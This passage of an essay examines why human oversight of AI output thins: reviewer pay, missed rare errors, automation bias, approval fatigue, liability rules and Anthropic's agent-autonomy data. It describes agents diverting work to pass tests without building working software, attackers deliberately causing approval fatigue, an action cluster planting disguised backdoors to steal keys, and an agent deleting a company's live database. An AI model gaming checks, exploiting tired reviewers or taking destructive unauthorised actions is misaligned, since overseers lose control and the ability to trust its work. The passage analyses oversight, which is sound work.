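With these numbers, the worse AI is cheapest when an error costs between about $42,000 and $125,000. Below that range the firm should drop the reviewer, and above it the firm should overpay the reviewer. If the firm could observe effort and pay $1 for it, the better AI with a careful reviewer would cost only $61 per output.

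Catalini and colleagues mention an earlier model by Susan Athey and co-authors in which an organisation may also hold back investment in AI reliability so that people keep gathering information. According to Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, Athey's work also implies that if human effort is essential but poorly rewarded, the best AI may be one whose decisions the person dislikes, because that gives the person a reason to pay attention.

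An experiment on fact-checking suggests that the loss of effort can be small. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked online participants to classify statements as true or false, sometimes showing them an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, but their own judgements became only slightly less precise. Hiding the AI's estimate to keep them working was not worthwhile.

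The best policy in that experiment let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o in their calculations with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026, involving people barely improved accuracy. Dropping the reviewer may therefore reduce accuracy very little for some tasks. But the study counted all mistakes equally, so it is weak evidence about work in which one rare error can be disastrous.

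### Paying for caught errors and planting known ones

Paying for each error caught, rather than for each correct output, lowers the firm's average payment. The bounty must still be $1,250 when the AI errs 0.1% of the time, but the firm pays it on only 0.08% of outputs, an average of $1 per output. Someone must confirm that each catch was a real error, or reviewers will profit from objecting to correct work. At two minutes per output, a careful reviewer would also wait about 42 hours between bounties on average, and would probably want extra pay for the uncertainty.

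*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when a bonus rewards something other than a useful correction. In the study, 180 people had up to five minutes to classify 30 distorted images with AI advice. One group earned £0.06 per correct answer. A second earned £0.03 per correct answer, plus £0.03 if they chose to solve the image themselves and got it right. A third earned £0.03 per correct answer, plus £0.06 for solving the image themselves when the AI had low confidence.

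| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Bonus only when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The general bonus greatly reduced reliance on the AI but slightly lowered accuracy. Some participants collected it by choosing to "solve" an image and then submitting the AI's answer. The targeted bonus worked better, though people found the task more demanding and finished fewer images. It also depended on the AI accurately estimating when it was likely to be wrong, which many systems do poorly.

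Yin and colleagues propose that the firm instead plant errors in a small share of the AI's outputs and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error and the catch rate is 80%, a $25 bonus is enough to make $1 of effort per output worthwhile. A careful reviewer earns the bonus on 4% of outputs, or about one in 25, so the average bonus is again $1 per output, however rare the AI's natural errors become. The planted errors also let the firm measure the catch rate.

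The method works only if the firm knows the right answers and reviewers can't recognise the planted cases without doing a proper check. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes, which look natural but may be scarce. If a reviewer misses a planted error, the firm must also remove it before it does damage. This is easy when the error is a label in a dataset but harder when it is a command an agent is about to run. The experiments by Yin and colleagues were simulations that assumed how workers respond to pay, so they don't show that real reviewers would behave this way.

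Planted errors can also be used without bonuses. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that reviewers who miss one could get a break, different duties or retraining. It also warns that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse the results in performance reviews, and that reviewers may learn to do well on the tests rather than the job.

### People miss rare things even when they are looking

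Pay is only part of the problem, because people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

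Radiologists had raised the concern earlier, and later experiments found the effect with letters, simulated baggage scans, road hazards, mammograms and skin lesions. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that it also affects trained radiologists and US airport screeners. Their targets are rarer than those in most experiments. For example, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a figure of three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America.

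Inattention seems to explain much of the tendency to miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, base that conclusion on a study of 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the tendency, which suggests that better incentives could help. Habit may also matter. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how people who keep answering "absent" can start to give that answer too quickly.

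The effect has been hard to reduce. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, but these bursts also caused more false alarms. Adding a different, more common target did not help. So if a firm plants typing mistakes for a reviewer to find, that practice may not help the reviewer notice a wrong account number. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that inserting known test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each image.

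These experiments mostly used pictures. A reviewer of an AI-written contract has to reason about the text as well as search it, so the size of the effect may differ. The direction is probably the same, since a reviewer's mind can also wander during a long run of correct contracts.

### Following the machine's answer

In visual search, people have to find the target themselves, whereas a reviewer of AI output also sees the AI's answer, which automation bias can make persuasive even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with what they believed were an AI system's suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

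| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were simulated, so these figures may not apply in a working clinic. But 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, which means automation bias can be severe when errors are common.

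People sometimes trust machines too little. *Transparent systems, opaque results* says that people generally rely on automated diagnosis more as it improves, but by less than the improvement justifies. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment also gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. A reviewer can therefore reject good answers on one task and accept bad ones on another.

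Trying harder doesn't always help either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained defects that caused no visible failure. They ran tests, inspected outputs and believed they had checked enough, but they hadn't produced the evidence that would have exposed the defects, and some misread the evidence they had.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people verifying an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors in the standard log of its actions. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A firm that judges reviewers by their activity, speed or confidence could therefore misjudge their accuracy.

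### Approval fatigue and fading skill

Approval fatigue sets in when people see so many requests for permission that they stop paying attention to what they approve. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that draws on earlier research rather than new experiments, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi explain why software agents are likely to cause it. The user has to judge whether each step is safe while trying to get a task done. The agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them. A run of routine requests encourages quick, habitual decisions, and people don't easily switch to slow analysis when a dangerous request arrives.

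They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people approve quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core weakness of confirmation prompts, and that Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to cause the fatigue deliberately.

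One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that judging a search result is much easier than keeping track of a plan while an agent carries it out. That is plausible, but much of their evidence about agents comes from users' own accounts. Letting an agent finish a unit of work before a person reviews it, or having it ask permission only for consequential actions, can also reduce the load.

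Reviewers may also lose the skill to recognise errors. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as machines improve, and are then least prepared when a machine fails. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the share of cases people must work on themselves to keep their skill constant:

forgetting rate / (learning rate × AI error rate + forgetting rate).

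If the learning rate is ten times the forgetting rate, people must handle 50% of cases themselves when the AI errs 10% of the time, and 91% when it errs 1% of the time. Handling 91% of cases themselves would remove most of the reason for using the AI.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from cases the AI gets wrong. If people learn half as much from checking a correct answer as from checking a wrong one, the required share rises only from 15% to 17%. Skill loss would still be a reason for regular unaided practice, but a more reliable AI would hardly make that loss worse.

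### When less checking is the right response

When reviewers pay less attention, the share of errors they catch can fall from 80% to 10% while the firm still truthfully reports that a person reviewed every output. A falling catch rate isn't always harmful, though, because careful checking is wasteful once errors are rare enough.

*Counting the Bandages* models an ideal reviewer who keeps looking for errors until another minute of checking would save less than a minute on average. If an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to fix, and a missed error wastes ten hours, checking is not worthwhile when the AI's error rate is below 0.85%.

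| AI error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Outputs with an uncaught error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

Oversight becomes thin because there are fewer errors to catch. The catch rate falls from 92% to zero, but the share of outputs with an uncaught error never rises.

The same behaviour is harmful if the reviewer overestimates the AI. Someone who believes the error rate is 1% when it is really 10% will check for 0.8 minutes and let errors through in 8.5% of outputs, ten times as many as necessary. This saves about 12 minutes of work per output but adds 33.5 minutes overall, because someone has to deal with the extra errors. Underestimating the AI by the same factor wastes only 7 minutes. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, find in a similar model that people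 who overrate an AI system can reduce their effort so much that a more capable system produces worse results.

Less checking is also harmful when the reviewer correctly judges how reliable the AI is but has no stake in the outcome. If the AI errs 0.1% of the time and an uncaught error costs $1 million, a careful look that takes $1 of effort prevents $800 of losses on average. A reviewer on a fixed wage gets none of that. Firms that reserve dangerous work for their most reliable systems may therefore have the least attentive reviewers there, unless they test the reviewers with planted errors or hold them responsible for what they miss.

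## Who bears the loss when an error goes unchecked

The specialist's check in the earlier example cost $50 and caught half of the errors. It was well worth making because each uncaught error cost the firm $50,000. Suppose instead that each uncaught error costs society $50,000 in total, of which the firm bears only $5,000. With an error rate of 1%, the check is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $50,000 = $250 to society but only 0.01 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $25 to the firm. Because the check costs $50, the firm saves $25 by skipping it, while society ends up $200 worse off.

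If H is the social loss and s is the share of it that the firm bears, the firm's break-even error rate is

c / (d × s × H).

In this example, if the firm bears a tenth of the loss, the break-even rate rises from 0.2% to 2%. The check pays for itself only if the firm bears at least 20% of the loss.

Firms still check more when the stakes are higher, as long as their share of the loss stays the same. A firm that bears a tenth of a $500,000 loss gains $250 from the same $50 check, so it will run the check. Oversight of dangerous work thins when the firm's share of the loss falls as the harm grows.

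A firm can also lose more from an error than society does. One embarrassing mistake may drive customers to an equally good competitor, which gains most of what the firm loses. The firm may then pay for checks that cost more than the social harm they prevent.

### How part of the loss escapes the firm

When an error harms an outsider, the firm usually pays only if that person notices the harm, traces it to the firm and makes a successful claim. If half of the victims know that an automated system made the decision, and a fifth of those recover their full loss, the firm bears 10% of the total loss.

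Many people never learn there is anything to contest. A job applicant rejected by software may get the same short email as one rejected by a recruiter. Others know but may have no right of appeal, or a lawyer may cost $5,000 when the claim is worth $2,000.

Small losses spread across many people are also hard to recover. A billing system that overcharges 50,000 customers by $1 each takes $50,000 in total, but no customer will hire a lawyer to recover $1. A regulator or a group lawsuit can combine the claims, but only after someone notices the pattern.

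Some harm takes years to appear. A flaw in a building's design might cause no trouble for a decade, and a firm with a 5% chance of closing each year has only about a 60% chance of lasting that long. The manager who saved money by checking less may have left well before then.

Finally, a firm can't pay more than it has. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. Take a firm with $1 million in assets whose AI system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $100 million of harm each time it acts. A check that catches half of these errors is worth $500 per action to society but only $5 to the firm. If the harm were $1 billion, the check would be worth $5,000 to society and still $5 to the firm.

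A firm can lose no more than it owns, so once the damage from an error exceeds that amount, the firm's share of the loss shrinks as the damage grows. This is the clearest reason to expect thin oversight of dangerous work, though it applies mainly to small firms and to disasters big enough to bankrupt large ones.

### Risks that firms share

An error can also add to a risk that the whole economy bears. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms keep the gains from unverified AI agents while everyone shares the risk of hidden failures. They call this the "Trojan Horse" externality (an externality is a cost that falls on people outside the decision). Competition can make the problem worse, since a firm that pays for checks has higher costs than a rival that doesn't.

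A formal model by Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, complicates the apparent conclusion that firms will spend too little on verification. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* describes many small, identical firms that each give computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without producing software that does what the firm needs. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a common loss that destroys part of every firm's output becomes more likely. Each firm's effect on that probability is negligible, so its owner ignores it when deciding what to spend.

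Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, that makes diversion less rewarding for the agent. Pinter finds that, with the common risk, they may buy too much or too little of it. When all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, the firms compete for a fixed supply of workers, and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which pushes the agents partly back towards the unauthorised task. Individual owners don't allow for this, so they overestimate what verification will achieve. Without the common risk, they would buy slightly too much.

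The model supports a firmer conclusion about how owners divide their money. If all firms moved a little spending from AI capacity to verification, useful output would hardly change at first, but agents would divert less and the common risk would fall, so people would be better off overall. Firms can therefore spend too much on AI relative to verification even if their verification spending isn't too low in itself.

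These results depend on agents caring partly about the firm's profit and on there being a single industry with a fixed workforce. In the model, verification also changes what the agent does, whereas a human check stops an error after the agent has made it. A common loss takes the same fraction of income from workers and owners, so the model does not cover a firm that harms a particular group of outsiders.

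Nobody has measured the common risk. Pinter prompted four language models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss in a year. These estimates are only guesses, and some of the models' more pessimistic scenarios implied far higher risks.

### Whether the user or the developer should pay

Liability narrows the gap by making someone pay for the harm. With AI, either the business that uses the system or the company that developed it could be liable. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) compares these two options in a model of a professional, such as an engineer, who is considering a risky project. When the AI recommends going ahead, the engineer can follow the advice, pay to check it first or choose a safe alternative.

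If users are liable for all the harm to others, they check exactly when checking is best for society. In the paper's numerical example, a failed project does 20 units of harm to others and 4 to the user's reputation. A check costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations (confident outputs based on false information). A liable user checks if the AI's recommendations are right between about 57% and 95% of the time. Below that range the user chooses the safe alternative, and above it trusts the AI. If the developer is liable instead, the user never checks.

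If users are liable for errors, a developer in the model gains nothing by spending more on accuracy, because users can't see how much it has spent. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to improve the AI, but human checks weaken that reason. If users catch 80% of hallucinations, the developer has only a fifth as much reason to prevent them, so better human checking can lead to a less accurate AI.

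De Chiara and colleagues conclude that user liability can be the better rule only when it leads users to check. Once an AI system is so accurate that nobody would check it under either rule, developer liability is better because it still encourages the developer to improve the system.

They also find that developer liability can reduce AI adoption. They argue that users, knowing they won't bother to check if someone else pays for the harm, avoid the AI to protect their reputations. This is hard to reconcile with their model's formulas. At a given price and accuracy, shifting liability to the developer never makes the user's options worse, so a liable user who would adopt the AI and check it should be at least as willing to adopt it when the developer is liable.

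A more convincing reason for lower adoption in the model is that a developer who expects reckless use, and has to pay for the resulting harm, can charge so much that nobody buys the system. That could be a good outcome if the use would have done more harm than good.

The model assumes that whoever is liable can pay. De Chiara and colleagues cite Hay and Spier, who found that when a product's users harm others, it may be desirable to make the manufacturer cover what the users can't afford. A small firm's inability to pay is therefore an argument for holding a large AI developer liable too.

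### Insurance and reputation

Insurance can turn a possible future loss into a premium that a firm pays today. In the $50,000 example, an unchecked output causes an average loss of $500 and a checked one $250. If the firm were liable for the whole loss and its insurer charged these amounts, spending $50 on a check would cut the premium by $250.

Insurance gives a firm a reason to check its AI's work only if the insurer can tell whether the firm's reviewers are careful. With a flat premium, the firm gains nothing from checking because the insurer pays for the errors. Insurers have as much trouble as employers in telling whether reviewers are paying attention, although an insurer could ask to see how many planted errors they catch.

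Firms that can't pay for the harm they cause also have little reason to insure against it. In the $100 million example, full cover would cost about $1,000 per action, while the firm's own expected loss is $10. The firm is unlikely to buy that cover unless the law requires it.

Catalini and colleagues expect some companies to sell "Liability-as-a-Service", in which the seller both produces and insures the AI's results. Microsoft offered a limited version in 2023, when it promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can both attract users and commit the developer to avoiding infringement.

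Damage to reputation can punish errors that never reach a court, but only if people hear about them and can take their business elsewhere. Someone applying for public benefits, for example, can't choose another government. In the paper by De Chiara and colleagues, reputation is all that restrains users when there is no liability. Users then often check too little, because they count the damage to their own reputation but not the harm to others.

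### Legal duties to involve a person

A regulator can enforce a legal duty even if no victim sues. Two EU provisions are the main examples, and only one applies so far.

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of credit. The right does not apply when a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

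The European Commission proposed rewriting the article in November 2025. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, describes the proposal as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Barczentewicz (2026) writes in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Commission wanted to make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. A May 2026 draft from the Council, which represents the member states, moved that point to a non-binding recital and restored the "right not to be subject" wording.

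None of this is law yet, and as of December 2026 the original Article 22 still applies. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027.

Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many that employers use to hire and lenders use to judge creditworthiness. Developers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

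These duties don't start until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI within products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The amending law that delayed them entered into force on 27 July 2026 (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Requiring a firm to involve a person may have little effect if the firm's share of the loss stays the same. For instance, a rule could require the firm in the $50,000 example to have someone review every output, but let the firm choose how careful the review is.

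| Type of check | Cost | Catch rate | Loss prevented for society | Saving if the firm bears 10% | Saving if the firm bears 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | $50 | 50% | $250 | $25 | $75 |
| Quick glance | $1 | 2% | $10 | $1 | $3 |

A firm that bears 10% of the loss from an error loses $25 on each thorough check and breaks even on each glance, so it will choose the glance. It then reviews every case but catches only 2% of the errors. A firm that bears 30% of the loss will choose the thorough check, because it gains $25 from each one and only $2 from each glance.

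Ben Green (2021), a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably do the oversight these policies ask of them. Green also concluded that the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for harm the algorithms cause. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green says the reviewers behind decisions such as Gmail account bans have many cases and little time.

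Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after public review and democratic approval. This would directly address how often reviewers catch errors, though testing reviewers for every system would be expensive.

The existing duties can reasonably be defended. Article 14 calls for effective oversight, so a regulator could decide that a reviewer with five seconds per case doesn't satisfy it. Under EU guidance on Article 22, rubber-stamping already doesn't count as human involvement. A required reviewer also gives victims someone to appeal to, which may help them recover their losses.

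De Chiara and colleagues offer some support for this defence. They consider a rule that shifts liability from users to the developer only if the users checked the AI's output. The rule gives users such a strong reason to check that they do so more often than is worthwhile.

But this can fail in the model if a court can confirm that a check took place but not its result, and users have little reputation at stake. Some users will then check only to escape liability, and go ahead with the project even when the check shows that the AI's advice is unreliable. Green's criticism therefore holds unless someone outside the firm can measure the results of checking, for example by planting errors.

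### Where checking should be thinnest

If a firm's own losses determine how much it checks, oversight should be thinnest where the people harmed have the least power to make the firm compensate them. A company whose software agent deletes its own database bears the loss without any lawsuit. De Chiara and colleagues note that a user who bears all the harm will behave as well without a liability rule as with one. A firm has much less reason to check when the harm falls on a job applicant who never learns what went wrong.

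The same difference can arise within one system. Suppose a lender loses $8,000 when its AI wrongly approves a loan, while a wrong refusal costs the lender $500 in profit and the applicant $8,000. If 1% of decisions are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, checking an approval saves the lender $64 on average and checking a refusal saves it $4. If each check costs $20, the lender will check approvals but not refusals, although a wrong refusal does about as much total harm as a wrong approval.

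Testing this prediction means comparing work with similar stakes and checking costs where different people bear the loss. The prediction would be weaker if firms carefully checked decisions about people who can't sue or leave, unless a regulator had forced them to. Thin oversight where the firm pays for nearly all of its errors would also weaken it, because that would suggest that the cost of checking or a low error rate matters more than who bears the loss.

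## Software agents

When a company's software agent damages the company's own systems, the company pays for much of the damage. Software agents are therefore a useful test of whether oversight is thin mainly where outsiders bear the loss. Much of the data about these agents comes from Anthropic, which sells them.

### How an agent acts and where a person can step in

An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a file editor, a web browser or an expenses system. Each tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a loop in which the model plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person. In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, finds the amount and the vendor, chooses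 a category and files the claim. If the expenses system flags a hotel bill as too high, the agent might ask to look up the company's policy before trying again.

The user can approve each of an agent's tool calls before it runs. Anthropic lets users choose which types of action need approval, so an agent might read a calendar freely but have to ask before sending an invitation. The user can also approve a plan at the start, interrupt the agent while it works or review the result at the end.

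Reviewing an agent's plan, following its work and reviewing its result catch different errors. A plan can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the task, but it won't include a command the agent improvises partway through. Reviewing the result can catch a bug in a program before anyone uses it, but it comes too late for an email the agent has already sent. Following the work is harder still when an agent hands parts of a task to other agents working in parallel, because the user no longer has a single sequence of actions to read.

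### Why approving every call gets expensive

If a programmer who earns $60 an hour takes 10 seconds to read and approve a command, each approval costs about $0.17. A task with six commands therefore costs $1 to supervise, and one with 60 costs $10.

The real cost is higher, because the programmer has to stay while the agent works. If the agent makes those 60 requests over an hour, that costs up to $60. If the programmer does something else and notices each request five minutes late, the task takes five hours longer. Spending five minutes reviewing the plan and ten reviewing the result would cost $15, and that cost rises much more slowly with the number of commands.

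Some tasks are getting longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of these turns lasted at least 45 minutes in January 2026, up from just under 25 minutes the previous autumn. A later Anthropic analysis found that people use the tool for an average of 20 hours a week. An agent that asked for approval once a minute would make 1,200 requests in that time.

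People also catch fewer dangerous commands later in a session. In the experiment where paid testers saw one dangerous command, Anthropic found that testers refused it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more other requests. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each approval costs $0.17, stopping a dangerous command costs about $980 early in the session and $3,300 later.

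Approval fatigue is a likely reason for the fall. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run individual actions, but they reject 39% of plans. They probably think harder about plans, although they may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach.

### How closely people supervise agents

Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, also looked at agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which connects customers' software to Claude, and had Claude label each call using the surrounding instructions and conversation.

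About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. In 73%, a person appeared to be involved in some way, though this could include someone who gave the agent instructions without looking at each command. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer.

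If a company could identify the irreversible calls in advance, it would have time to check them carefully. Spending a minute on each of those 8,000 calls would take about 133 hours, while spending ten seconds on every call in the sample would take about 2,770 hours.

The study also compared simple tasks with complex ones and, in Claude Code, new users with experienced ones.

| Measure | Simplest tasks or new users | Most complex tasks or experienced users |
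|---|---|---|
| API calls with a person involved | 87% | 67% |
| Claude Code sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Under full auto-approval, the agent takes every action without asking permission. The auto-approval figure for new users covers people with fewer than 50 completed sessions, and the interruption figure covers people with around 10. The auto-approval rate passes 40% by about 750 sessions.

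### Less checking or a different kind of checking

These figures may mean that people check less when the work is harder. The share of calls with nobody involved rises from 13% on the simplest tasks to 33% on the most complex, as we would expect if the effort of approving a long series of actions discourages people from checking.

Anthropic prefers another explanation, that experienced users stop approving each step and instead monitor the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this. Complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users, which would help explain the lower human involvement on the API.

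But more interruptions don't necessarily mean that people catch more errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users provided missing technical context or corrections in 32%. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for similar reasons, they add context or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns. Experienced users may also attempt harder work, which would need more correction even if they watched the agent no more carefully.

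The data on interruptions also come from Claude Code, while the comparison between simple and complex tasks uses data from the API. We can't tell whether anyone at a business is watching an agent that works without approvals, because a person who watches without intervening may not appear in the data.

The agent's own questions replace some of the lost checking. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. These questions refer decisions to the user, but most aren't about safety. When Claude stopped, it was to offer a choice of approaches in 35% of cases and to get approval or confirmation before acting in 11%.

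Less intervention can also be efficient. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening at the old rate might have prevented few errors.

### Complex work is not always risky work

The fall from 87% to 67% doesn't directly support the hypothesis, because the most complex tasks aren't necessarily the ones where errors do the most harm. Writing a compiler, one of Anthropic's examples of a complex task, can take thousands of steps, but the programmer can test the compiler before anyone relies on it, while a single command may be enough to delete a customer database.

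In a separate analysis, Anthropic had Claude score the risk of each API call from 1 to 10, where 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Claude also scored autonomy, which was low when the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions and high when it was acting independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group. A small number of groups scored high on both risk and autonomy.

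| Group of actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting disguised backdoors to steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that systems are running normally | 1.1 | 8.0 |

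Apart from the backdoors, which were probably security tests, the riskier actions in this table had less autonomy. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because Anthropic chose these groups for their unusually high risk or autonomy scores. Low autonomy also doesn't guarantee coverage, since an agent that obeys an instruction to delete some files has low autonomy even if nobody checks which files it deletes.

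Averages can hide the most dangerous actions, too. A group of routine maintenance commands might have an average risk of 2 even if one of them would wipe a company's records. Anthropic also left out groups with too few calls or customers, so the plot omits rare uses.

In a sample the researchers checked, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none, so 73% is probably too high for the activity it could see. Customers may also have staff who review the agent's work later, outside the API, and the 73% would not count that review. Some calls were simulations, possibly including the cryptocurrency trades.

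The sample came from a single provider, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. It counted calls rather than tasks, so a long programming job with hundreds of file edits had far more weight than a task in which an agent sent one important message.

Newer figures suggest that Claude Code users have moved further away from approving each action. Anthropic reported in August that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Since 14 August, a model has approved actions in place of the user by default in new sessions on most of Anthropic's paid plans for individuals and small teams. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems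 themselves.

### What people miss when they review finished work

Reviewing the result avoids dozens of interruptions, but it helps only if reviewers can find the errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested whether they can in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent browses the web for the user. The system displays the agent's plan, a written description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

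In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In another task, a participant believed a log that listed three items in a restaurant order when the browser showed only two.

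The second study tested three ways of summarising the agent's work. A flowchart showed its actions in order, a written summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist showed the task's requirements and the assumptions behind the answer.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 7.1 minutes |
| Written summary with links | 52% | 4.9 minutes |
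| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 9.0 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. Flowcharts encourage this mistake because a sensible sequence of steps can include one the agent carried out badly. But participants saw each type of summary with different tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the gap. The times also include participants talking through their reasoning.

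For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full log and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. New participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original one, with half of each set wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web.

Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77% with the new display. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and the gain came entirely from two fewer objections to correct answers. The new display cut the average time to catch an error from 271 seconds to 230, but participants who missed an error were more confident with it, averaging 4.8 out of 7 rather than 3.6.

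The researchers wrote the checklists by hand, and automatically generated ones might work less well. The study also had too few participants to rule out a modest improvement in the catch rate. But people who knew they were supposed to look for errors, and had almost four minutes per answer, still missed nearly half the errors. At $60 an hour, each review would cost just under $4.

### The PocketOS deletion

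On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides software to car rental businesses. According to Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, the founder, Jeremy Crane, had given a routine task to an agent in the programming tool Cursor, which was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes, when it found that a credential didn't match.

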